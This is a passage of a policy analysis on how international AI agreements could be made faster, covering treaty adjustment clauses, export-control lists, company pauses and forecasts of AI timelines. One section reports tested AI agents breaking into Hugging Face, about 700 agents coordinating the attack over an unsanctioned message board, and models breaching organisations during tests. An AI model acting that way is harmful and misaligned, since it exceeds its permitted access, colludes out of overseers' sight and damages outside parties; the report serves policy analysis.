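The designers want the coalition to form early because they expect economic pressure to become less effective. AI that automates its own research could turn a small lead into a permanent one, and a government that believes it is close to that point may accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory. But middle powers would probably agree to such costly measures only after a severe scare, which could also convince Washington or Beijing that superintelligence is near and worth racing for.

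Critics also expect the United States to press members one at a time to leave, using offers or threats. One of the designers conceded that the first version did not address this, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. Guest was sceptical of the whole route because he saw no good way to compel the United States and China to join an agreement they did not want, and thought they would make one themselves if they did. He considered it most practical for the United States and its allies to agree informally on terms before approaching China, which would give allied middle powers an early say. Forethought similarly advises middle powers to help the United States and make use of its need for them in the contest with China.

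MIRI argues that an agreement could work without worldwide membership if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold important parts of that supply chain, but American companies design most of the chips and own the largest clouds. A coalition without the United States would have far less control than the one MIRI describes.

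### Was the summer of 2026 a risk awareness moment?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Weeks later, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

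These events alarmed people inside the companies. OpenAI paused part of its training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Governments did much less. Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September under which, as the Associated Press put it, the companies would "self-police". Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step required a company to give up anything of great value.

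Guest had in mind measures costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. By that standard, the summer may have been a risk awareness moment for some company leaders, but probably not for American policymakers. The June order against Anthropic shows that Washington will act drastically over AI, but it acted alone, over cybersecurity, and reversed the order in 18 days. The researcher who built on Guest's forecast had put the chance of such a moment among policy elites by 2026 at 60%, partly because warning incidents might occur. Such incidents have since occurred, but policy has changed little.

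The concept is also hard to test, because a weak response to an incident can mean either that the moment has not arrived or that governments failed to use it. After every incident, people can therefore go on believing that the real alarm is still ahead.

### Have prepared texts shortened talks?

A ready plan does not help if the great powers distrust each other. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, a detailed scheme for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the two sides reached no agreement.

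Prepared texts have saved time when governments already agreed on the aim. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the limited test ban in under two weeks, drawing heavily on a Western draft from the previous August. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states turned existing IAEA guidelines into two conventions within five months. However, neither case involved new inspections. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which East and West could not agree how to verify, and the Chernobyl conventions dealt with warning and assistance. The AI drafts depend on intrusive inspection, so these precedents are weaker evidence that they could be agreed as quickly.

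Talks have been slow when governments were alarmed but had not agreed on an aim. Leaders proposed a pandemic treaty in March 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading. Governments disagreed about whether it should concern vaccine sharing, funding, supply chains or prevention, and members of the World Health Organization adopted a text only in May 2025. That took about four years, the same as Guest's forecast for AI. The agreement leaves countries in control of their own health policies.

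The closest precedent for preparing verification in advance is the comprehensive test ban. A group of government scientists began work on a seismic monitoring network in 1976. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated from 1977 to 1980 without agreeing on a ban, and multilateral talks opened only in 1994. By then delegations could build on methods the group had already tried out, and they completed a treaty in less than three years. This preparation could not make the remaining states ratify the treaty, but the monitoring stations are running anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

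## The view that faster, revisable agreements should replace treaties

Preparation can shorten a negotiation, but it does little to speed up ratification or keep a text current after signature. Some writers therefore want middle powers to use instruments that take effect soon after agreement and that governments can revise often. Some of these are treaties with unusual clauses, while others have no legal force or work through the domestic law of each country that joins. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals on advanced AI, applies the same idea to national regulation by proposing definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

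None of these devices is new. Diplomats developed most of them for ships, chemicals and trade.

### Treaties that parties can change without starting again

In a framework convention, states first agree on a general aim, modest duties such as sharing research, and a way to add protocols, which are separate treaties that set specific limits. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, asked its parties to cooperate but restricted no chemicals. When British scientists published evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, governments already had a forum in which to respond. They signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in 1987, two and a half years after the convention. That was not much quicker than the NPT talks, and a framework can also stall. The 1992 climate convention used the same approach, but its first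 protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, did not enter into force until 2005.

The Montreal Protocol's more useful feature for AI is its adjustment clause, Article 2(9), which lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals they already control. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. A party can then propose a new limit, which the secretariat must send to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the limit, provided they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new limit binds all parties, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them.

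In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, just under eight months later. The parties adjusted the protocol at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original text would have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in richer countries by the late 1990s, but after two rounds of adjustment those countries had to stop using them almost entirely from 1996.

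Adding a new chemical is harder, because it takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997 the parties used both procedures at one meeting. The adjustments took effect six months after the United Nations notified the parties. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect ten months after its target date of 1 January 1999.

Shipping conventions use tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. Under older conventions, an amendment took effect only after a large share of the parties, often two-thirds, had formally accepted it, and many governments never replied. Between 1966 and 1973, none of the amendments to the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) gathered enough acceptances. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, devised tacit acceptance in response, and governments wrote it into the 1974 version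 of SOLAS.

To amend SOLAS, the convention on ship safety, a government sends its proposal to the IMO, which circulates it six months before a committee considers it. If two-thirds of the parties voting approve, the amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. Six months after acceptance, it takes effect for every party that did not object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. An AI version that weighted objections by computing power, as SOLAS does by tonnage, would probably let the United States block any change alone.

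Provisional application lets states apply all or part of a treaty from a set date while their legislatures consider ratifying it. The United Nations' *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) treats this as an ordinary option under the law of treaties. A state can usually stop by giving written notice, as it can under the 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross maritime boundaries.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the longest-running example of provisional application. Eight countries began applying it in January 1948 as a stopgap until a planned trade organisation existed. The US Congress never approved that organisation, so the GATT governed much of world trade for 47 years without formally entering into force. However, members had promised to apply much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, which protected many old trade barriers.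 This would matter less for AI, since few countries have old AI laws to protect. But a government that needs new legislation to send inspectors into private data centres could not start applying an inspection agreement, even provisionally, until that legislation passed.

### Why states choose agreements that expire

States can also agree for a fixed term and plan to renegotiate. Such terms are common, even though an end date seems to make a promise less credible. In a random sample of international agreements, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a limited duration (*The Continent of International Law*, 2016). About half of security treaties do too, with an average term of five years, according to her figures as cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*.

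Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains the choice with a formal model. Two governments expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will be divided only by living under it. They can sign one long agreement, or a short one followed by a renegotiation that corrects the division. Renegotiation takes resources, so it is worthwhile only if the possible error in the division is large enough.

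Suppose an agreement will produce 100 units of benefit in its second period, and each side expects 50 but is equally likely to get 70 or 30. If each side values its benefit by the square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 47.9 units. A renegotiation that restores the even split is therefore worth 2.1 units to each side. With possible results of 90 and 10, the gamble is worth only 40 units and the renegotiation is worth 10. A government that expects to lose 5 units by renegotiating would choose the long agreement in the first case and the short one in the second.

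Noise, which Koremenos defines as changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect in the model. When there is a lot of noise, a government whose position worsens cannot tell whether the agreement caused this, so it learns less before the renegotiation and has less reason to plan one. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos later tested the predicted effects of uncertainty and risk aversion on a random sample of agreements and reported strong support for them. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* responds that the existing legal and institutional setting also has a significant effect on how long agreements last.

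Her main case was the NPT, in which middle powers won a fixed term. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. As Onderco recounts, a German official worried that the treaty would stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology, and Switzerland objected that nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for a permanent commitment. Italy proposed a renewable term with an exit on six months' notice, which the Soviet Union rejected. Germany wanted five to ten years. The final text set the term at 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. By 1995, when the parties made it permanent, these governments no longer objected.

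The theory has mixed implications for AI. Governments know very little about who would gain from limits on frontier models, which favours short terms. But with a new leading model every seven weeks, they would also struggle to separate the effects of an agreement from those of other changes. Shared tests and incident reports would make this easier, so they are useful even before any limits exist.

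The model also assumes that bargaining power stays the same between negotiations, which is doubtful for AI. If Leicht is right that the position of middle powers is weakening, they would get worse terms each time they renegotiated, and might do better with a long agreement signed now. A great power that expects to pull ahead has reason to prefer a shorter one. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state makes a concession whenever it accepts terms that make it harder to leave.

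### Routes without a treaty

Export-control groups can change their rules more quickly because their members don't have to ratify the changes. Australia started the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients bought through ordinary trade. More than 40 governments now take part. They keep common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each has made a non-binding commitment to require export licences for the items listed. Before a member approves a sale that another has recently refused, it consults the member that refused, so that the refusal does not simply pass the business to a competitor.

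The group decides by consensus. Between its annual meetings it can use a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. After a meeting in February 2020, members used this procedure to add 24 chemicals that can be used to make nerve agents. The United States had put them in its export rules by June.

A similar list for AI would need American participation, and it would suit chips better than models, which a company can offer online without shipping anything. A single hostile member can also block updates to a list. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and advanced technology, and updating the arrangement's lists became very difficult after the invasion of Ukraine. Several members, including Britain, Japan and the United States, have since gone outside the arrangement to adopt matching controls on items such as quantum computers.

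The International Organization for Standardization says technical standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, as long as the NPT negotiations took. Standards are voluntary until a law, contract or purchasing rule refers to them. After that they can spread widely, because world trade rules push governments to base regulations on them. Philippe Metzger leads the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes many of these standards. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world.

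Shared testing comes closest to keeping pace with releases, because testers can examine each model in the weeks before it comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this since 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and counts similar bodies in ten other countries. But the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models. In October 2026, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers to stop giving Britain early access, then changed its mind. Britain apparently had no say in the original request, and its access depends on Washington not making that request again.

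Neighbouring countries can also align their rules. A commentary in Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, discusses an Australian article that describes coordination in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as a "third path" in AI governance. The commentator, who works at a research institute in Beijing, approves of regional rules but warns that strict ones could become market barriers and divide the world into separate systems. China has an interest in this advice because its companies want to sell AI in the region.

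The proposal with the most direct effect on companies came from Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that met agreed safety requirements, including tests before deployment and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. Each government could impose the condition under its own law, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to sign anything. Companies would save a great deal of time if one test counted everywhere, but the governments would have to agree to accept each other's results.

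### Changing a threshold, step by step

Suppose a group of states requires developers to give testing institutes access to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The states put this number in an annex and copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause. In January 2027, Canada's institute finds that a model trained with a third of that amount of computing can help amateurs attack power grids, and Canada proposes a lower threshold.

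The secretariat has to circulate the proposal six months before a meeting, so the earliest possible vote is in July. If the states approve the change then and the UN takes about two months to issue its formal notice, as it did in 1995, the notice would come in September. The lower threshold would take effect six months later, in March 2028, 14 months after Canada proposed it. If the annual meeting were in June instead, Canada would miss the deadline and wait another year for a vote. The change would take effect in February 2029, after 25 months.

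The other procedures have different delays, which the table compares with the seven weeks that each top model stays in the lead and the four months that the time horizon takes to double. The first three rows include the six months' notice before a vote.

| Procedure | Delay from proposal to effect | Changes of leading model | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment that states must ratify (Montreal Protocol, 1997) | about 32 months | 20 | 256-fold |
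| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS, shortest period) | 24 months | 15 | 64-fold |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol, 1995) | 14 months | 9 | 11-fold |
| Export-control list (Australia Group, 2020) | about 4 months | 2 or 3 | 2-fold |

Even the quickest of these takes longer than one release cycle. But a threshold does not have to change with every new model. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, a computing threshold would be about 3.6 times too high after 14 months. The institutes would miss some dangerous models in that time, though probably not the most capable ones, which tend to use the most computing.

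The parties could also write the expected trend into the annex. The Montreal Protocol set its cuts years ahead, limiting CFC use in richer countries to a quarter of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. An AI annex could lower the threshold by two-thirds every January unless the parties voted to stop it. They would then need the slow procedure only for unexpected changes.

Drug control has a faster way to respond to unexpected developments. Under the 1961 drug convention, the World Health Organization recommends controlling a substance, and a UN commission of member states votes on the recommendation. The decision binds each country once it is notified, although a country can ask for a review. A similar commission for AI could probably change a threshold within a few weeks if it met online at short notice.

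### Layers and pledges

Few advocates of flexible agreements think one instrument would be enough. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, draws on two decades of talks about state behaviour in cyberspace. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, and the next round deadlocked in 2017. The columnist, a defence and technology adviser, concludes that decade-long consensus talks are too slow for AI and proposes a layered approach instead.

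Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding national laws. Internationally agreed capability thresholds would trigger tests before deployment, and states would have to report serious incidents across borders. A scientific body like the UN's climate panel would establish shared facts. Inspectors would verify compliance by monitoring computing power, as the IAEA model suggests, but only for the most capable systems. A statement by 20 countries and the EU in autumn 2026 came close to this design, according to the column, but the United States, China and India did not sign it.

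The advantage is that the layers can start at different times. Middle powers could set up the scientific body and incident reporting among themselves within a year or two, and could keep thresholds in an adjustable annex. The other two layers, which would constrain the leading companies most, still depend on the great powers. The binding laws would have to be American and Chinese, because that is where the laboratories operate, and IAEA-style inspections would almost certainly need a treaty. The columnist accepts that the design cannot succeed without China.

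Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, prefers the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a model for AI. Under it, each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. This helped governments move quickly. The agreement entered into force less than 11 months after adoption, and President Obama could join without a Senate vote. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Palacio proposes combining regularly updated commitments of this kind with common thresholds, mandatory incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Political bodies would impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

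The Paris Agreement has no such consequences, and its compliance committee must avoid punishing anyone. Palacio's version would therefore be harder to negotiate. It would also need a shorter update cycle than the Paris Agreement's five years, since the leading AI model would change about 37 times in that period. The Paris Agreement was easy to join but also easy to leave, and the United States has left it twice.

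### Would anyone be bound?

Critics object that these agreements are quick to make because they require little of anyone. Chatham House describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most major companies have agreed to follow, as contested, non-binding and therefore open to geopolitical pressure. In November 2026, Canada and five other states signed a declaration with ten AI companies that promised some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it.

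Informal rules do not remove the slow work of defining terms either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that relies on the term "critical safety incident". It notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and, four years later, had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The framework would also require a government body to test models before release, but that body could not block a model, and companies could go ahead if testing ran past a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the testers' capacity, and an adjustable annex that set a low threshold for testing could overwhelm them.

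Defenders answer that voluntary norms still create habits of consultation and a common vocabulary, as The Indian Express says of the cyber norms. Voluntary norms can also become law. Britain already tests models by voluntary arrangement, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the British government is considering legislation to make companies report serious incidents. This argument is fairly strong for testing and reporting, which companies have some reason to accept. It is much weaker for a limit on training, because a company that complied would lose its lead if a rival ignored the limit.

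Adjustment clauses also require trust, because a state that accepts one agrees in advance to rules it has not seen and may vote against. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could accept this because the clause covered only chemicals they already controlled, and because neither rich nor developing countries could outvote the other group. They also broadly agreed on the science. Chatham House doubts that governments agree on basic facts about AI, and argues that enforcement becomes impossible when states keep disputing whether anyone has complied.

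Careful drafting would help with the voting more than with the facts. An AI agreement could limit adjustments to numbers and, like SOLAS, exempt states that object in time. It could also require a majority among the countries with frontier laboratories, though today that would give the United States and China a veto. Without such protection they would probably stay out, leaving middle powers to adjust rules for models they do not build.

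Conditional market access avoids that problem, since the companies need customers whether or not their governments sign. The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce nearly 30% of world GDP. But the condition works only if enough of them hold to it, because any one of them could attract investment by admitting untested models. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access has already made middle powers less willing to adopt strict rules, and that few countries outside Europe have followed the EU's approach to AI. A policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen".

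Delay would also hurt the buyers. If tests took three months and the lead changed every seven weeks, companies in the bloc would usually work with a model one or two places behind the best. The US government could also order American developers not to cooperate, as it briefly asked them to do with Britain. The condition would then cut the bloc off from American models, and the developers would lose the revenue.

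Supporters have two partial answers. The first is supply-chain leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, thinks small groups of countries can increase this leverage by pooling their strengths. The second is to ask for less at first. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, such as critical infrastructure. Many buyers there are public bodies or companies that already answer to a safety regulator, so a government could require tests through its existing purchasing and licensing rules without closing its whole market to anyone.

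## The view that AI development should be slowed to give diplomacy time

Adjustable annexes and shared tests are attempts to keep up with the release cycle, but other people want to lengthen the cycle. A leading model typically stays in first place for seven weeks, and that period depends on decisions by a few companies, which choose when to start a training run, how many people work on it and when to release the model. Governments can overrule these companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government did so twice in the summer of 2026, first with Anthropic's two models and then with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had to delay and split into restricted tiers.

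Both interventions held back finished models. Slowing development also means holding back training and research, where each company controls only its own schedule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. Two AI companies may likewise both prefer a slower race, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

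### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The next day it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories believed that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI abilities could grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of frontier AI development.

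The letter calls on governments to prepare tools that would let society "buy time" later, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains, but it does not call for a slowdown yet. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race because none will stop alone. OpenAI's official response, in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*, was that the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future".

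The letter names no particular tools, but they would probably include the monitoring and inspections that a treaty would need anyway. Starting on them early would therefore help diplomats even if AI development did not slow down.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

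His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

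Amodei says pacing AI development does not mean halting it. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably AI systems do what people intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The extra time is therefore mainly for safety research, though he also mentions public deliberation as a benefit. A year or two is also much less than the four years Guest expected an agreement to take.

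Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation in November. It would let testers block the training or release of a dangerous model and make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and wants companies to stop altogether.

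Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly what Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

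OpenAI published a different plan on the same day as Amodei's second essay. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the limits rising as safeguards improve. OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI notes that the plan gives governments no particular role and does not explain who would check compliance. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diplomats could do more with Amodei's plan, because governments can align their laws but would not be parties to an agreement between companies.

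### Objections from Washington, Beijing and Meta

The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority and dismisses international guardrails. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Other American politicians disagree. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

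China also criticised the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China seems unlikely to slow down at the request of people who also want to restrict its access to chips, unless it fears the technology as much as they do.

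Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He is right that companies can hold back a product without a treaty. But OpenAI also held back, and it cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A company that slows down unilaterally cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

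The objection about China depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the Americans would gain six months for diplomacy and lose six months of their lead. However sharply they slowed, each month gained would take a month off the lead. The most they could gain before China caught up is six to twelve months, which at best reaches the low end of Amodei's range. To gain two years, they would need China to slow down too, and that would take the kind of understanding the extra time is meant to allow.

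The blog mtslive speculates in *America First* that foreign companies depend heavily on American models, so a slowdown by American companies would slow everyone. American action alone might then work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much sooner. The blog admits having little evidence for this and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. If the guess is right, the slowdown would be easier to arrange, but middle powers would have no part in arranging it.

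The suspension of nuclear tests in the late 1950s is a precedent for stopping a technology while diplomats talk. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in late 1958 and negotiated over a test ban for almost three years, but they had not agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had not joined the suspension, tested its first bomb in 1960. It is encouraging that the suspension began quickly and without a treaty, but it did not last long enough to settle the dispute over inspections.

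### What the companies' own pauses slowed

OpenAI has paused some model training twice. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models being prepared for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet Hong tested GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2, which came out in November. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it had confidence in additional safeguards, and it is unclear whether the pause has fully ended.

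Anthropic's pause was still in force in early December. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay was not a response to a particular incident and that Anthropic's current models remain available. The company is using the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

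Amodei considers a six-week pause substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is slightly less than the median lead of a top model. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 27% in six weeks, so the pause delays a fairly small part of a year's progress even if no rival moves ahead in the meantime.

The pauses have had no visible effect on the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI's top score in November was, if anything, above its earlier trend. But companies had probably done much of the training for the autumn's models before they paused, and any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear only in 2027. The pauses moved skilled people to safety work and gave them time to repair known weaknesses, but they helped diplomats very little, since no company tied its restart to progress in negotiations.

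### What middle powers could add

Britain has the most developed plan for using this time. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims, none of which limits the speed of development: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit.

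Britain and similar countries may have most to offer on the third aim. A slowdown needs people who can confirm that companies are complying, and Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The British institute's staff already know how to test unreleased models. Beijing might also accept evaluators from a third country more readily than American ones, though neither great power has offered to admit them.

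Countries that supply chipmaking machines or memory could also slow the growth of computing power by limiting exports. These limits would not affect chips already installed, and the United States could retaliate against any country that imposed them. Restricting market access is a weak tool too, because the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei takes place inside companies before they have anything to sell abroad. A company can use a model to build the next one even if other countries refuse to buy it.

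Middle powers therefore cannot impose a slowdown alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, reports that one insider wants something like the "coalition of the willing" that supports Ukraine. Another thinks success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The article adds that the Ukraine coalition has spent almost two years working on security arrangements that are not yet in place.

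The Manchester summit will be about 14 months after Amodei's first essay, long enough for the leading model to change nine times at the recent rate. Burnham conceded that the world cannot wait until the summit and wants international work to start at once, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Would one or two years be enough?

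If alarm in the great powers began in September 2026, Guest's forecast of four years (range two to eight) would put a signed agreement in September 2030 (range 2028 to 2034). Whether that would be soon enough depends on which forecast of AI progress one believes.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo expected an automated coder, a system able to do all the programming at a leading AI company, by mid-2028. Eli Lifland, his co-author, expected one by mid-2030. In July the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, the median expert forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050.

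Guest's range runs from half his central estimate to twice it. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) fits those three numbers exactly and gives a rough chance that talks would finish before each milestone. The table shows the years from September 2026 to each milestone, with that chance in brackets.

| Milestone and forecaster | No slowdown | One extra year | Two extra years |
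|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo (mid-2028) | 1.8 (3%) | 2.8 (20%) | 3.8 (45%) |
| Automated coder, Lifland (mid-2030) | 3.8 (45%) | 4.8 (67%) | 5.8 (81%) |
| First general AI system, Metaculus (October 2032) | 6.1 (84%) | 7.1 (91%) | 8.1 (95%) |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute (2050) | about 24 (over 99%) | about 25 (over 99%) | about 26 (over 99%) |

A slowdown matters most if one of the automated-coder forecasts is right. On Lifland's date, four years of talks would end about two months too late, and one extra year would let them finish ten months early. On Kokotajlo's date, the talks would still end about two months too late even with two extra years, though the added time would raise the chance of success from almost nothing to nearly even. If the Metaculus forecast is right, extra time helps only if talks last more than six years. If the institute's median expert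 is right, diplomats already have plenty of time, and slowing down to give them more would mostly delay AI's benefits.

These estimates assume that serious talks take place. Guest put the chance of such talks at only about 40%, even if both governments were alarmed, which would reduce Lifland's 67% to about 27%. The estimates also cover only the period up to signature, and inspectors would still have to be hired after that.

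The forecasts concern different events, so they are not directly comparable. An automated coder might arrive years before AGI, which the institute defines as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. All four forecasts date from July or earlier, so they mostly predate the acceleration Amodei describes. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's date for a coder, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

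The starting date may be the most generous assumption. By the autumn of 2026 Burnham's government was clearly alarmed, but Guest's count depends on alarm in Washington and Beijing. If that alarm came in September 2027 instead, the agreement would also come a year later, and a one-year slowdown would only restore the chances in the first column.

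## Why some treaties took decades and others months

Guest's four-year forecast is an average across agreements that took very different amounts of time. After the Chernobyl accident, governments wrote a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in five months. The comprehensive test ban took 42 years from first proposal to adopted text. In most such cases diplomats, scientists or campaigners worked for years before a much shorter period of serious bargaining.

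### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

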